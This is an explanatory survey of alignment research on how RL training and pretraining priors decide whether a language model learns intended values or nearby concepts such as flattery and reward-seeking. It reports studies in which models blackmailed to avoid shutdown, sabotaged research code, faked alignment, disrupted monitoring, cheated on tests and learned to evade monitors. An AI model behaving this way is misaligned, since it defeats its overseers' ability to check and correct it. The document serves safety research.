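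Belrose and Pope come closer to this worry when they discuss an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that natural selection could not make frogs aim at flies rather than at little black dots, because both aims catch the same food where most dots are flies. He took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope take it as an objection to the idea of precise inner goals. In their view, talk of goals just describes patterns of behaviour, and a system that behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters.

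We can accept this view of goals and still worry. A frog that snaps at any black dot will go hungry in a tank full of black pellets. A model can fail in a similar way on tasks that its graders judged wrongly, or on tasks unlike any they scored. Developers plan to use models on such tasks because they want help with work that people cannot easily check.

### Characters learned from text

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is the most developed account of how a human-like character could survive later training. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or "personas", including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, so one can predict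 the effect of the training by asking what sort of character that is.

The main evidence is a 2025 result that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the training examples had nothing to do with either. If the models had learned only to write insecure code, their other behaviour would not have changed.

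The persona selection model explains the result by what the code implies about its writer. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. The model also predicts that the effect should disappear if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice. Models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

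The effect also occurs with traits other than malice. After training on archaic names for birds, a model gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the 19th century.

In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. They found a feature, which they called the "toxic persona", that became more active after the narrow training. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. In ordinary text, it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a concept the model had already learned from human writing.

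Lu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for good behaviour. They identified a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with helpful human professionals near the Assistant's end. The direction already exists in the pretrained versions, so later training did not have to create a helpful character from scratch. But emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's usual position, so training's selection of that character is not fully stable.

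These findings are good evidence that training can select broad human concepts. They don't show that it favours good ones, since the same mechanism produced one persona that aimed to help people and another that aimed to rule them. If raters reward flattery, the persona selection model predicts that the Assistant will become more of a flatterer. It also suggests that the effect of rewarding an error depends on what the error implies about the Assistant's character, as well as on how often it occurs. Rewarding an honest mistake about tax should do less damage than rewarding a deliberate lie, even if both earn the same score.

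### Exams, flattery and pleasing the boss

Human writing describes many people who want approval or good marks. Students learn what the examiner likes, salespeople flatter customers, and employees tell their boss the project is going well. The experiment with the flattery feature showed that models also have an internal representation of flattery. Chen and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found that training data can strengthen or weaken such representations. Training could therefore select the concept of a flatterer, just as it could select the concept of a helpful professional.

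How strongly a model leans towards each concept probably depends on the situation. A question about a biopsy resembles a visit to the doctor, where we expect honesty. A programming task with a list of tests resembles an exam, and in human writing, people taking exams mostly want to pass. So a model could have a good prior for conversation and a worse one for the tasks developers now use for much of their RL.

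An experiment at Anthropic supports the idea that the setting matters. In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this and concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When a model had to act on its own with software tools, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

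Pretraining supplied a bad prior in this case. Many fictional AI systems are villains, and models seem to have learned from them. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and Claude's later training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

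### Changing what models read about AI

If models learn from stories about AI, developers can change the stories. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of doing this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

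The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI with its own goals. The scenarios were divided into two groups, and the synthetic documents covered only situations like those in the first group.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
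|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data helped much more than removing examples of bad behaviour. The effect extended to scenarios that the added documents did not cover, and it lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with these documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

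Other results are harder to explain. After the same later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Documents about well-behaved AI also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues did not test RL, and a multiple-choice answer may show only what the model expects an AI to do, not what it would do itself in a long task.

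OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to fill these gaps. "Midtraining" here means extra training on documents between pretraining and the later stages. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on as many bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

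On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies still scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly performed similarly, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. In agentic tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. RL affected the results more than the documents did.

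However, the models' scores on every conversational test except blackmail improved during RL on these tasks. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour from RL. The improvement counts against the simple view that models learn good behaviour in pretraining and lose it during RL.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success when they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was written to be about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through RL.

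The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about various AI systems, while Anthropic's documents described the model's intended character in detail. The later training also differed. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so it is not surprising that the benefits lasted. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack its reward in tasks that encourage it.

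They also found that explaining good behaviour works better than just showing it. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the assistant's values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A plausible reason is that a bare refusal is consistent with many motives, such as caution, obedience or failing to notice the opportunity, while an explanation makes clear which motive the developers have in mind.

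### When examples leave the motive open

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* provides the most direct test of whether a prior can settle the choice between two concepts. In it, a model assigns crews to trading voyages for an imaginary shipping business. The model can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that has no rule about price and gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work that year.

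The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the job from the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was always the correct choice under the charter. The examples fitted both motives equally well, as the tidy invoice repair fits all four concepts.

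When following the charter and maximising profit later meant choosing different crews, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. The difference came from the text they had been trained on beforehand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

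The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. These outweighed a document collection of 190 million tokens (pieces of words). The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit only 46% of the time.

The change did not show in conversation. The copy that had mostly abandoned the charter could still recite it, and said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit. With the 164 examples, the copy also became less likely to follow the charter as the extra cost of the charter's choice rose, whereas without them it followed the charter whatever the extra cost.

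Documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. In another version, the models were trained on documents about all seven of the charter's clauses but on examples of only five. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller Gemma model from 26% to 37%.

RL weakened the prior even without conflicting examples. In a different Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the job by imitation, but by only 8 when it learned through RL. With RL, the model came to prefer the cheaper crew whether or not it had read about the charter. When a version of the model reasoned before answering, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

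This is a little surprising, because both motives recommended the rewarded answer on every training task. One possible explanation is that comparing prices is easier than applying several rules in order, so a model that tries to follow the charter makes mistakes and loses the reward more often than one that looks for the lowest price. If that is right, two concepts that agree on every correct answer can still earn different average rewards because one is harder to act on. Being honest about a complicated subject may likewise be harder, and so earn less reward, than saying what the listener already believes.

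The shipping results may understate how durable a model's concern for honesty is. The charter was invented and appeared only in synthetic documents, while honesty appears throughout human writing, in many kinds of situations. The 164 examples were also clear and consistent, whereas graders' errors are usually messier. The researchers ran most versions only once and believe that AI companies probably have better methods. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a prior by how well it does when nothing opposes it.

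### How long a prior lasts

Research on skills gives some support to the claim that models never try much of the misbehaviour that would earn reward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that RL improves a model most on tasks close to what it can already do. In one study, a model had stopped improving under RL, but RL could improve it effectively after more pretraining on text rich in certain kinds of reasoning. RL seems mainly to strengthen and combine abilities the model already has.

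If motives work the same way, this protects against strange strategies better than against familiar vices. A model may never try an elaborate attack on the computer that stores its rewards, but it will certainly try agreeing with a user, and will sometimes write code just to pass the tests, because people do both. The protection probably also shrinks as models become more capable and explore more during training.

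Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still has a substantial influence on the behaviour of current models, even after RL, but expect this influence to decline as developers use more RL. Marks and colleagues are less sure that it will decline. They did not find the persona selection model any less useful during 2025, when RL grew substantially, but think it could become less useful. The evidence on how much later training can add is mixed. Models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities.

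Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could pursue a nearby concept even if every character it plays is human-like. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until it finds one the user enjoys. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of the characters cared about it. Someone examining the Assistant's values would miss this goal, because it lies in how the mechanism chooses characters.

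A tendency from pretraining can also persist in one setting but not in another. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic experiment that produced a model that pursued reward hacking when writing code but behaved well in conversation. We would expect this if only the coding tasks rewarded cheating. The o3 results fit too, since that model's promises came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though it was pretrained on as much text about honesty as any other language model.

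The argument from pretraining is therefore strongest when the competing concepts earn the same reward. A good prior can then decide which concept the model learns, and developers can strengthen that prior by choosing the text the model is trained on. If a competing concept steadily earns more reward, the prior mainly delays the shift towards it, as the earlier calculation with odds of 9 to 1 illustrated. To keep the intended concept, developers must then end training early enough, correct the graders' errors, or add rewards that favour it.

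Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used RL in realistic scenarios to train for beneficial traits. Behaviour improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training scenarios didn't cover, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

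## Can reward design pick out the intended concept?

Jagadeesh and colleagues achieved a broad improvement in behaviour with RL, but a model might behave well across dozens of benchmarks either because it cares about people or because it has learned what the graders of such scenarios like. Developers can try to favour the first motive by changing the tasks, the grader, the task instructions, or the parts of the model that training updates.

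### Cases where the concepts disagree

The most direct method is to add tasks on which the concepts lead to different actions, and to score those tasks correctly. To separate goodness from flattery, developers could include users who are proud of bad work, and reward kind but accurate criticism. If a tenth of the tasks are like this, flattery earns an average reward of 0.90 and honest criticism earns 1.00. In the earlier calculation, each update multiplied a policy's influence by exp(0.1 × its average reward). At that rate, a model that started at 9 to 1 in favour of flattery would reach even odds after about 220 updates.

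The added tasks don't counter reward-seeking in the same way, because a reward-seeking AI that perfectly predicts the grader will get at least as much reward as an honest one on any task.

Developers also can't include every kind of disagreement in training, so they depend on what the AI learns generalising to other situations. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses this with an economic model. A developer picks some situations and prescribes what an agent should do in them. The agent follows these instructions, adjusts its general bias as a result, and acts on the new bias in all other situations. In the model, the best training over-corrects, because exaggerated examples shift the bias further.

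Training a model on inaccurate marks can reduce its overall error more than training it on accurate ones. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model marks people's poems 4 points too high, and training moves its bias on other poems halfway towards the bias in the examples. If the examples have accurate marks, the model will still mark other poems 2 points too high. If the examples' marks are 2.8 points too low, that error falls to 0.6 points. When a tenth of all poems are in training, using the low marks reduces the average squared error across all poems from 3.6 to 1.1, even though the model now marks the training poems 2.8 points too low.

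A language model might learn something else from harsh marks, such as a preference for discouraging people. Gao and Wolitzky's results also depend on what the developer knows. If the agent could end up with any bias at all, the developer gains nothing by relying on the lesson to carry over to other cases, and does best to correct the most important cases directly. Making the agent's preferences easier to change helps if the developer knows which biases are possible and full alignment is one of the possibilities, but otherwise it can do harm. Developers who don't know which nearby concepts a model might learn therefore can't count on either approach.

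### Written criteria and AI assistance

A grader who gives a letter one overall score may reward it for sounding confident. A rubric with separate scores for the amount, the explanation and the tone makes this less likely, but the model can then learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without meeting their intent. "Explains the error" could mean saying what went wrong, or just admitting that something did. If the judge accepts both, training doesn't favor the more demanding reading.

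Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe reward hacking as a kind of overfitting. In their account, general principles make some criteria more plausible than others, and the task narrows them down further. Each rubric is a guess at the right criteria, and a model that hacks its reward has fitted the quirks of that guess. Averaging over several rubrics can reduce this overfitting, but not if they all share the same flaw. Suppose a loosely worded rubric gives 2 undeserved points for a stock apology. The apology gains 0.4 points on average if only one rubric in five has the loose wording, but it still gains 2 if all five do.

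Written critiques capture more than yes-or-no checklists but are harder to turn into a score. Some systems revise their rubrics as the model improves, which could close loopholes. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria can then drift, because the model and its rubric change in response to each other.

Developers can also give an AI judge a few general principles, as Anthropic did in 2022 with a method called constitutional AI. A 2023 experiment listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* tested whether models could learn ethical behaviour from roughly one principle, "do what's best for humanity". A principle this short can only work if the judge already has a good concept of what is best for humanity. The judge would get that concept from pretraining, but the model being trained could still learn "what this judge considers best" instead.

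AI assistance makes human graders better informed. In another experiment on Anthropic's list, from 2022, a language model improved people's performance at a task. Graders with this kind of help stop rewarding the mistakes they can now see. But a model can still learn to simulate even the best-informed person, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues described.

### Exact checkers

Some graders don't make mistakes about what they check. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument gets no reward. For software, developers can write a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and reward the model for a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, so it rules out a fault in 2% of invoices that a set of test invoices could miss by chance.

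This stops an AI from earning reward for code that only looks correct, at least for the property in the specification. The AI could still learn to aim for "meets the specification" instead of the intended concept. Suppose developers ask for a program that sorts a list and specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, only a program that sorts the list can meet it.

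The invoice program is harder to specify. One specification is "The total equals the discounted price plus tax on that price." This rules out the original bug, and a proof would guarantee that the program meets it for every ordinary sale. But it doesn't cover how to treat refunds, and a program can meet it while overwriting the firm's archive. If the model also helps to write the specification, it can write one that is easy to meet. NIST says more generally that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions.

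Exact checking requires a specification, and nobody can write one for most of what people want from an assistant, such as breaking bad news gently to a patient. It therefore helps most in mathematics and programming. Even there, it doesn't determine which goal a model learns, because a model whose goal is to be useful and one whose goal is to satisfy the checker would both submit valid proofs.

### Permission to cheat

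Inoculation prompting changes the instruction instead of the reward. If some training tasks reward cheating, developers tell the model during training that cheating is fine, then remove that instruction afterwards. In an October 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat.

The method's most important test came a month later from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) is an annotated copy of their study. They took a pretrained model, used synthetic documents or prompts to teach it about ways to cheat, and then trained it with RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. One cheat made a program exit with a success signal before any tests ran. As they expected, the model learned to cheat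 pervasively.

It also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded, including cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and disrupting monitoring. When the researchers asked about its goals, its reasoning showed an intention to appear aligned in about half of its answers. When they had it work on the code for this study in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it attempted sabotage in 12% of runs. When they asked it to write a tool to detect reward hacking, the result was only 65% as effective as a normal model's.

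According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model seem aligned in chat but left it misaligned when programming. This is dangerous because developers might test the model mainly in conversation and miss the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies for the wider misalignment. Preventing the cheating prevented it, and more varied safety training reduced it. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, used a single line in the prompt to present cheating as acceptable. This cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model's rate of cheating stayed above 99%. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misalignment worse.

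The persona selection model predicts this pattern, because a programmer who cheats with permission is not defying anyone. The experiment is strong evidence that developers can change what an AI learns from a reward without changing the reward. A general permission also covers cheats that developers haven't discovered, whereas a penalty works only on those they detect.

However, the model still learned to cheat during training, so developers have to rely on it not cheating once the permission is gone. Permission removes the association between cheating and defiance, but a reward-seeking model still cheats whenever cheating earns reward, with or without permission.

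The association may also survive in a narrower form. Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that several remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, made models look safe on the usual tests. The misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the training context, so tests that never recreate that context would miss it. After inoculation, even a sentence that resembled the original permission but had the opposite meaning could trigger the misalignment. The effect was weaker but still present when models had learned from their own outputs, as they do in RL.

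### Early values and limited RL

Another approach is to give the model good values before RL and then keep RL from changing them much. Developers can influence those initial values through the documents they train the model on. In a preliminary experiment from January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but didn't demonstrate it. Reward hacking then increased or decreased depending on what the documents said.

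The usual penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, whose strength is β, limits later change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result about the best possible policy under this penalty, which implies for any two replies:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(difference in reward / β)

The shift has a limit, no matter how long training continues. The same limit applies to useful learning, so developers need a β that restrains the shift but still allows useful learning. For example, grader errors might give a flattering reply 0.02 more reward than an honest one. A working program might earn 0.5 more than a broken one, but the model can hardly ever write a working program at the start of training.

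| β | Honest over flattering reply, starting at 9 to 1 | Working over broken program, starting at 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 0.05 | 6 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 to 1 | Almost certain |
| 0.005 | 1 to 6 | Almost certain |

At β = 0.05, the model learns to program and stays mostly honest. A suitable β exists because the grader's errors are much smaller than the rewards for useful skills. No β would work if cheating earned as much reward as real success.

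IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives another reason to be careful with RL aimed at skills. In experiments by IBM and the University of Notre Dame, models learned exploits from such training. The exploits carried over to new tasks, and researchers could teach them to other models. They also became more common as the models became more capable. Because the models' real abilities improved too, limiting RL would limit both those abilities and the exploits.

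*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a more extreme plan that Byrnes proposed in 2023. Developers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it a very strong desire, and prevent later training from weakening it. The AI would then be much less likely to adopt the reward function's errors. But it might be stuck with a poor understanding of flourishing, because nothing would correct the concept when the AI met situations its developers had never imagined. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan, and thinks it is too crude to simply stop all changes to an AI's desires at a fixed time.

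An AI could also protect its own values, as people avoid cigarettes so they don't become addicted. It might avoid trying a form of cheating that would earn reward, so that it doesn't become inclined to cheat. This is welcome if its values are good, but an AI with bad values would resist correction in the same way.

### Finding out what the data teaches

Bhalla and colleagues propose checking which concepts a dataset rewards before training on it, which could help developers make better choices. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in a model, then test statistically which features distinguish the dataset's preferred answers from its rejected ones. A person reviews the list and marks concepts the model should not learn. In Dolci, a widely used open dataset, the method pointed to problems such as sycophancy and weaker resistance to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

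The researchers describe four ways of removing an unwanted concept:

- They can filter out the examples, or parts of examples, that teach it.
- They can ask for it in the prompt during training, which is inoculation prompting again.
- They can raise the concept's internal activity artificially during training, so that the model has no need to learn it.
- They can measure how strongly an answer expresses the concept and subtract that score from the reward.

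Like filtering, the last three account for the unwanted concept by some means other than changing the model's lasting behaviour.

To test this, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in each training stage to show a particular trait, such as overconfidence or avoiding conflict. A small Llama model acquired the trait. All four remedies could reduce it substantially, though filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that show throughout an answer.

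Overconfidence is a suitable target because the tools can find it in the text. Looking correct is a harder target, because if developers subtracted a score for it, the tidy invoice repair and the convincing but faulty one would lose about the same amount and still tie. Better knowledge of the data can reveal that a reward favours polish, but it doesn't help the grader identify which program works. The mathematics behind the method also assumes that the rewarded concepts vary independently, but correctness and the appearance of correctness rarely do.

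### Describing the grader to the model

Another way to deal with a biased grader is to describe the grader to the model. The August 2026 paper *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested this on a small Qwen model that had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the grader favored agreement.

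If all values of s are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. The reward therefore doesn't favor honesty if the model isn't given s. If the model is given s, it can learn to correct the user when s is below 1 and agree when s is above 1. After training, the researchers described to the model an evaluator with s = 0, a value not used in training.

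| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions, the model responded strongly to the descriptions, but in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

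In a second experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on news articles with four declared political slants, then asked it for unbiased ones. It wrote even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without the declarations. But the original Llama model did so 82.0% of the time before this training, so the declarations prevented only part of the decline. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, may also have favoured articles in the style of the related Claude model that wrote the training data.

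These results show that a model can learn to treat a grader's bias as a fact about that grader and stop acting on it. However, the addition task made this easier, because honest answers already earned more reward in about half of the training cases. If no available evaluator can answer a question, every evaluator described to the model might be wrong in the same way.

### Confining cheats to removable parameters

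On October 20, 2026, the trade press reported that Anthropic had found a way to correct cheating models, under headlines such as MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026). The source is almost certainly *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), posted on Anthropic's research blog the day before. Most of the researchers belonged to MATS, a research training programme, and one worked at Anthropic. The full paper is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

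Their method, GRAFT, starts from the familiar problem that a model penalised only when a monitor catches it cheating is rewarded for cheating in ways the monitor misses. In one small experiment, the researchers asked a model what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a faulty reward added 0.1 for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say that bananas are "indeed" yellow.

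GRAFT doesn't change the reward when the monitor flags something. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to throw away:

1. The model attempts a task with both sets active.
2. If the monitor flags the attempt, training updates only the disposable set, at double strength.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag it, training updates both sets.
4. In a separate environment without opportunities to cheat, the model also trains with only the permanent set active.
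5. After training, developers delete the disposable set.

Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a game in which the model had to combine given numbers into a target value, using each number once. The model returned its solution and a program to test it. It earned full reward if the solution passed that test, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passed, dropping the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first kind.

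| Training method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.7% |
| RL with no countermeasure | Most attempts |
| Penalty for flagged cheats | About 26%, by dropping the rule |
| New neurons, but with every update going to both sets | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Nearly zero |

With GRAFT, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before RL in a version of the game that allowed no cheating. Until the researchers deleted the disposable neurons, it used tests that always pass in up to 38% of attempts. The model could already earn full reward with this cheat, which the monitor recognised, and that is probably why the undetected cheats never developed.

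The results cover only small models and simple monitors. In the largest test, Qwen3-32B learned from recorded attempts instead of RL. It never cheated afterwards, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT in the main number game, but matched it in a version where only half the prompts allowed cheating.

GRAFT makes "pass the tests by cheating" less likely to remain in the finished model, and it avoids rewarding the model for evading the monitor. But it needs a monitor that recognises some examples of the problem. If raters like flattery and no monitor flags it, the permanent neurons will learn flattery.

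### Checks that developers don't train on

The penalised model in the number game had stopped writing tests that always passed, so the monitor detected no cheating. Ward and colleagues knew that the model still cheated in about a quarter of attempts because they had a separate test that was not used in training. Developers with only the monitor could have concluded that the penalty had ended the cheating.

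Training on a check can make it useless for detecting cheating. Suppose a training method produces a cheating model half the time, and a check catches 80% of cheating models and never fails an honest one. If a model passes, the chance that it is honest is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. Now suppose developers add the check to the reward and train until every model passes. If the cheating models have learned to get round the check, the chance that a passing model is honest is 50%, the same as without the check.

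Developers can slowly make a check less reliable by retraining until a model passes it. Suppose their method always produces cheating models, each with a 20% chance of escaping detection. In five attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Developers would do better to find and fix the cause of a failure, then use a fresh check. Even then, the failure influences what they do next, so a check they use often gradually becomes part of training.

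Rewards based on interpretability tools have the same weakness. If developers subtract a score for "deception" from the reward, they also reward the model for deceiving in ways the score misses. OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning and the model left them out. Developers may therefore learn more from some tools if they use them only to inspect the model, not to train it.

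EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing "canaries", evaluation problems that are easy to cheat on, as an early sign that a model is learning to cheat. Canaries are useful only while the model doesn't recognise them. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a new benchmark, and that two environments accounted for most of its cheating. After further tests, this looked more like skill at noticing particular kinds of test than general honesty. A hidden check therefore has to resemble real work and be kept out of the reward.

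### Being good and not getting caught

Byrnes, whose theory of approval in people suggested that human morality depends on a reward that responds to thoughts, believes that most reward functions have a fatal flaw because they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. *Reward Function Design* calls such functions "behaviorist". In practice, a behaviorist function that punishes lies punishes only the lies that someone notices. Byrnes argues that the AI will learn to avoid getting caught, because a successful lie goes unpunished and often brings some benefit.

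An AI might start by breaking a rule in some small way that nobody notices, getting what it wanted and earning reward. After many such episodes, it would have learned that breaking rules is generally good when nobody notices. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to apply this lesson on a large scale, for example by secretly copying itself onto the internet to gain money and power.

Byrnes argues that people are different because merely thinking about others' suffering can feel bad. In a thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. Byrnes would refuse even though nobody would ever know. In this theory, people learn to recognise suffering when others are present, and the brain doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. An AI with a behaviorist reward gets no such signal from harm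 that its grader can't see.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to design rewards that depend partly on what an AI is thinking. This would require a reliable way to read its thoughts, and a strong AI might learn to think in ways that this method misses. Access to its thoughts also wouldn't be enough, because Byrnes thinks some rewards that depend on an agent's internal state, such as curiosity, make alignment harder.

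The argument about visible behaviour is sound for the reward but less decisive for the finished model, because if two motives earn the same reward, training may leave an existing good motive in place. Byrnes applies the argument to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from RL. A model that already tends towards honesty after pretraining might need only modest pressure from reward to become useful, and might keep that tendency.

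*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that if feedback is mostly right, the simplest way for a model with a good prior to fit it may be to adopt the intended behaviour and ignore the occasional errors. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues fit this account. The stronger model reliably recovered more of the truth from its weak teacher's labels when it was first trained on extra unlabelled data related to the task. But *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also warns that errors such as a preference for agreement are systematic, and that a model can greatly increase its reward by learning a simple rule that exploits them.

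Random audits can make a motive to be honest and a motive to avoid detection earn the same reward. Suppose an undetected cheat gains 1 point, a detected one loses 10, and audits that the model can't predict catch one cheat in five. Cheating then earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average, so a model motivated only to avoid detection also behaves honestly. The prior can then determine which motive the model learns. This works only for cheats that an audit would recognise, and it fails if the model can tell which tasks developers will audit.

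A prior can't compensate for every error in the reward, however. In the calculation with β, a difference of 0.02 in reward left honesty ahead by 6 to 1 at β = 0.05. On a task that the model can't solve, a successful cheat may earn 1 and an honest report of failure 0. At the same β, this difference multiplies the odds of cheating by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. Developers would have to block the cheat, remove the task or reward the honest report.
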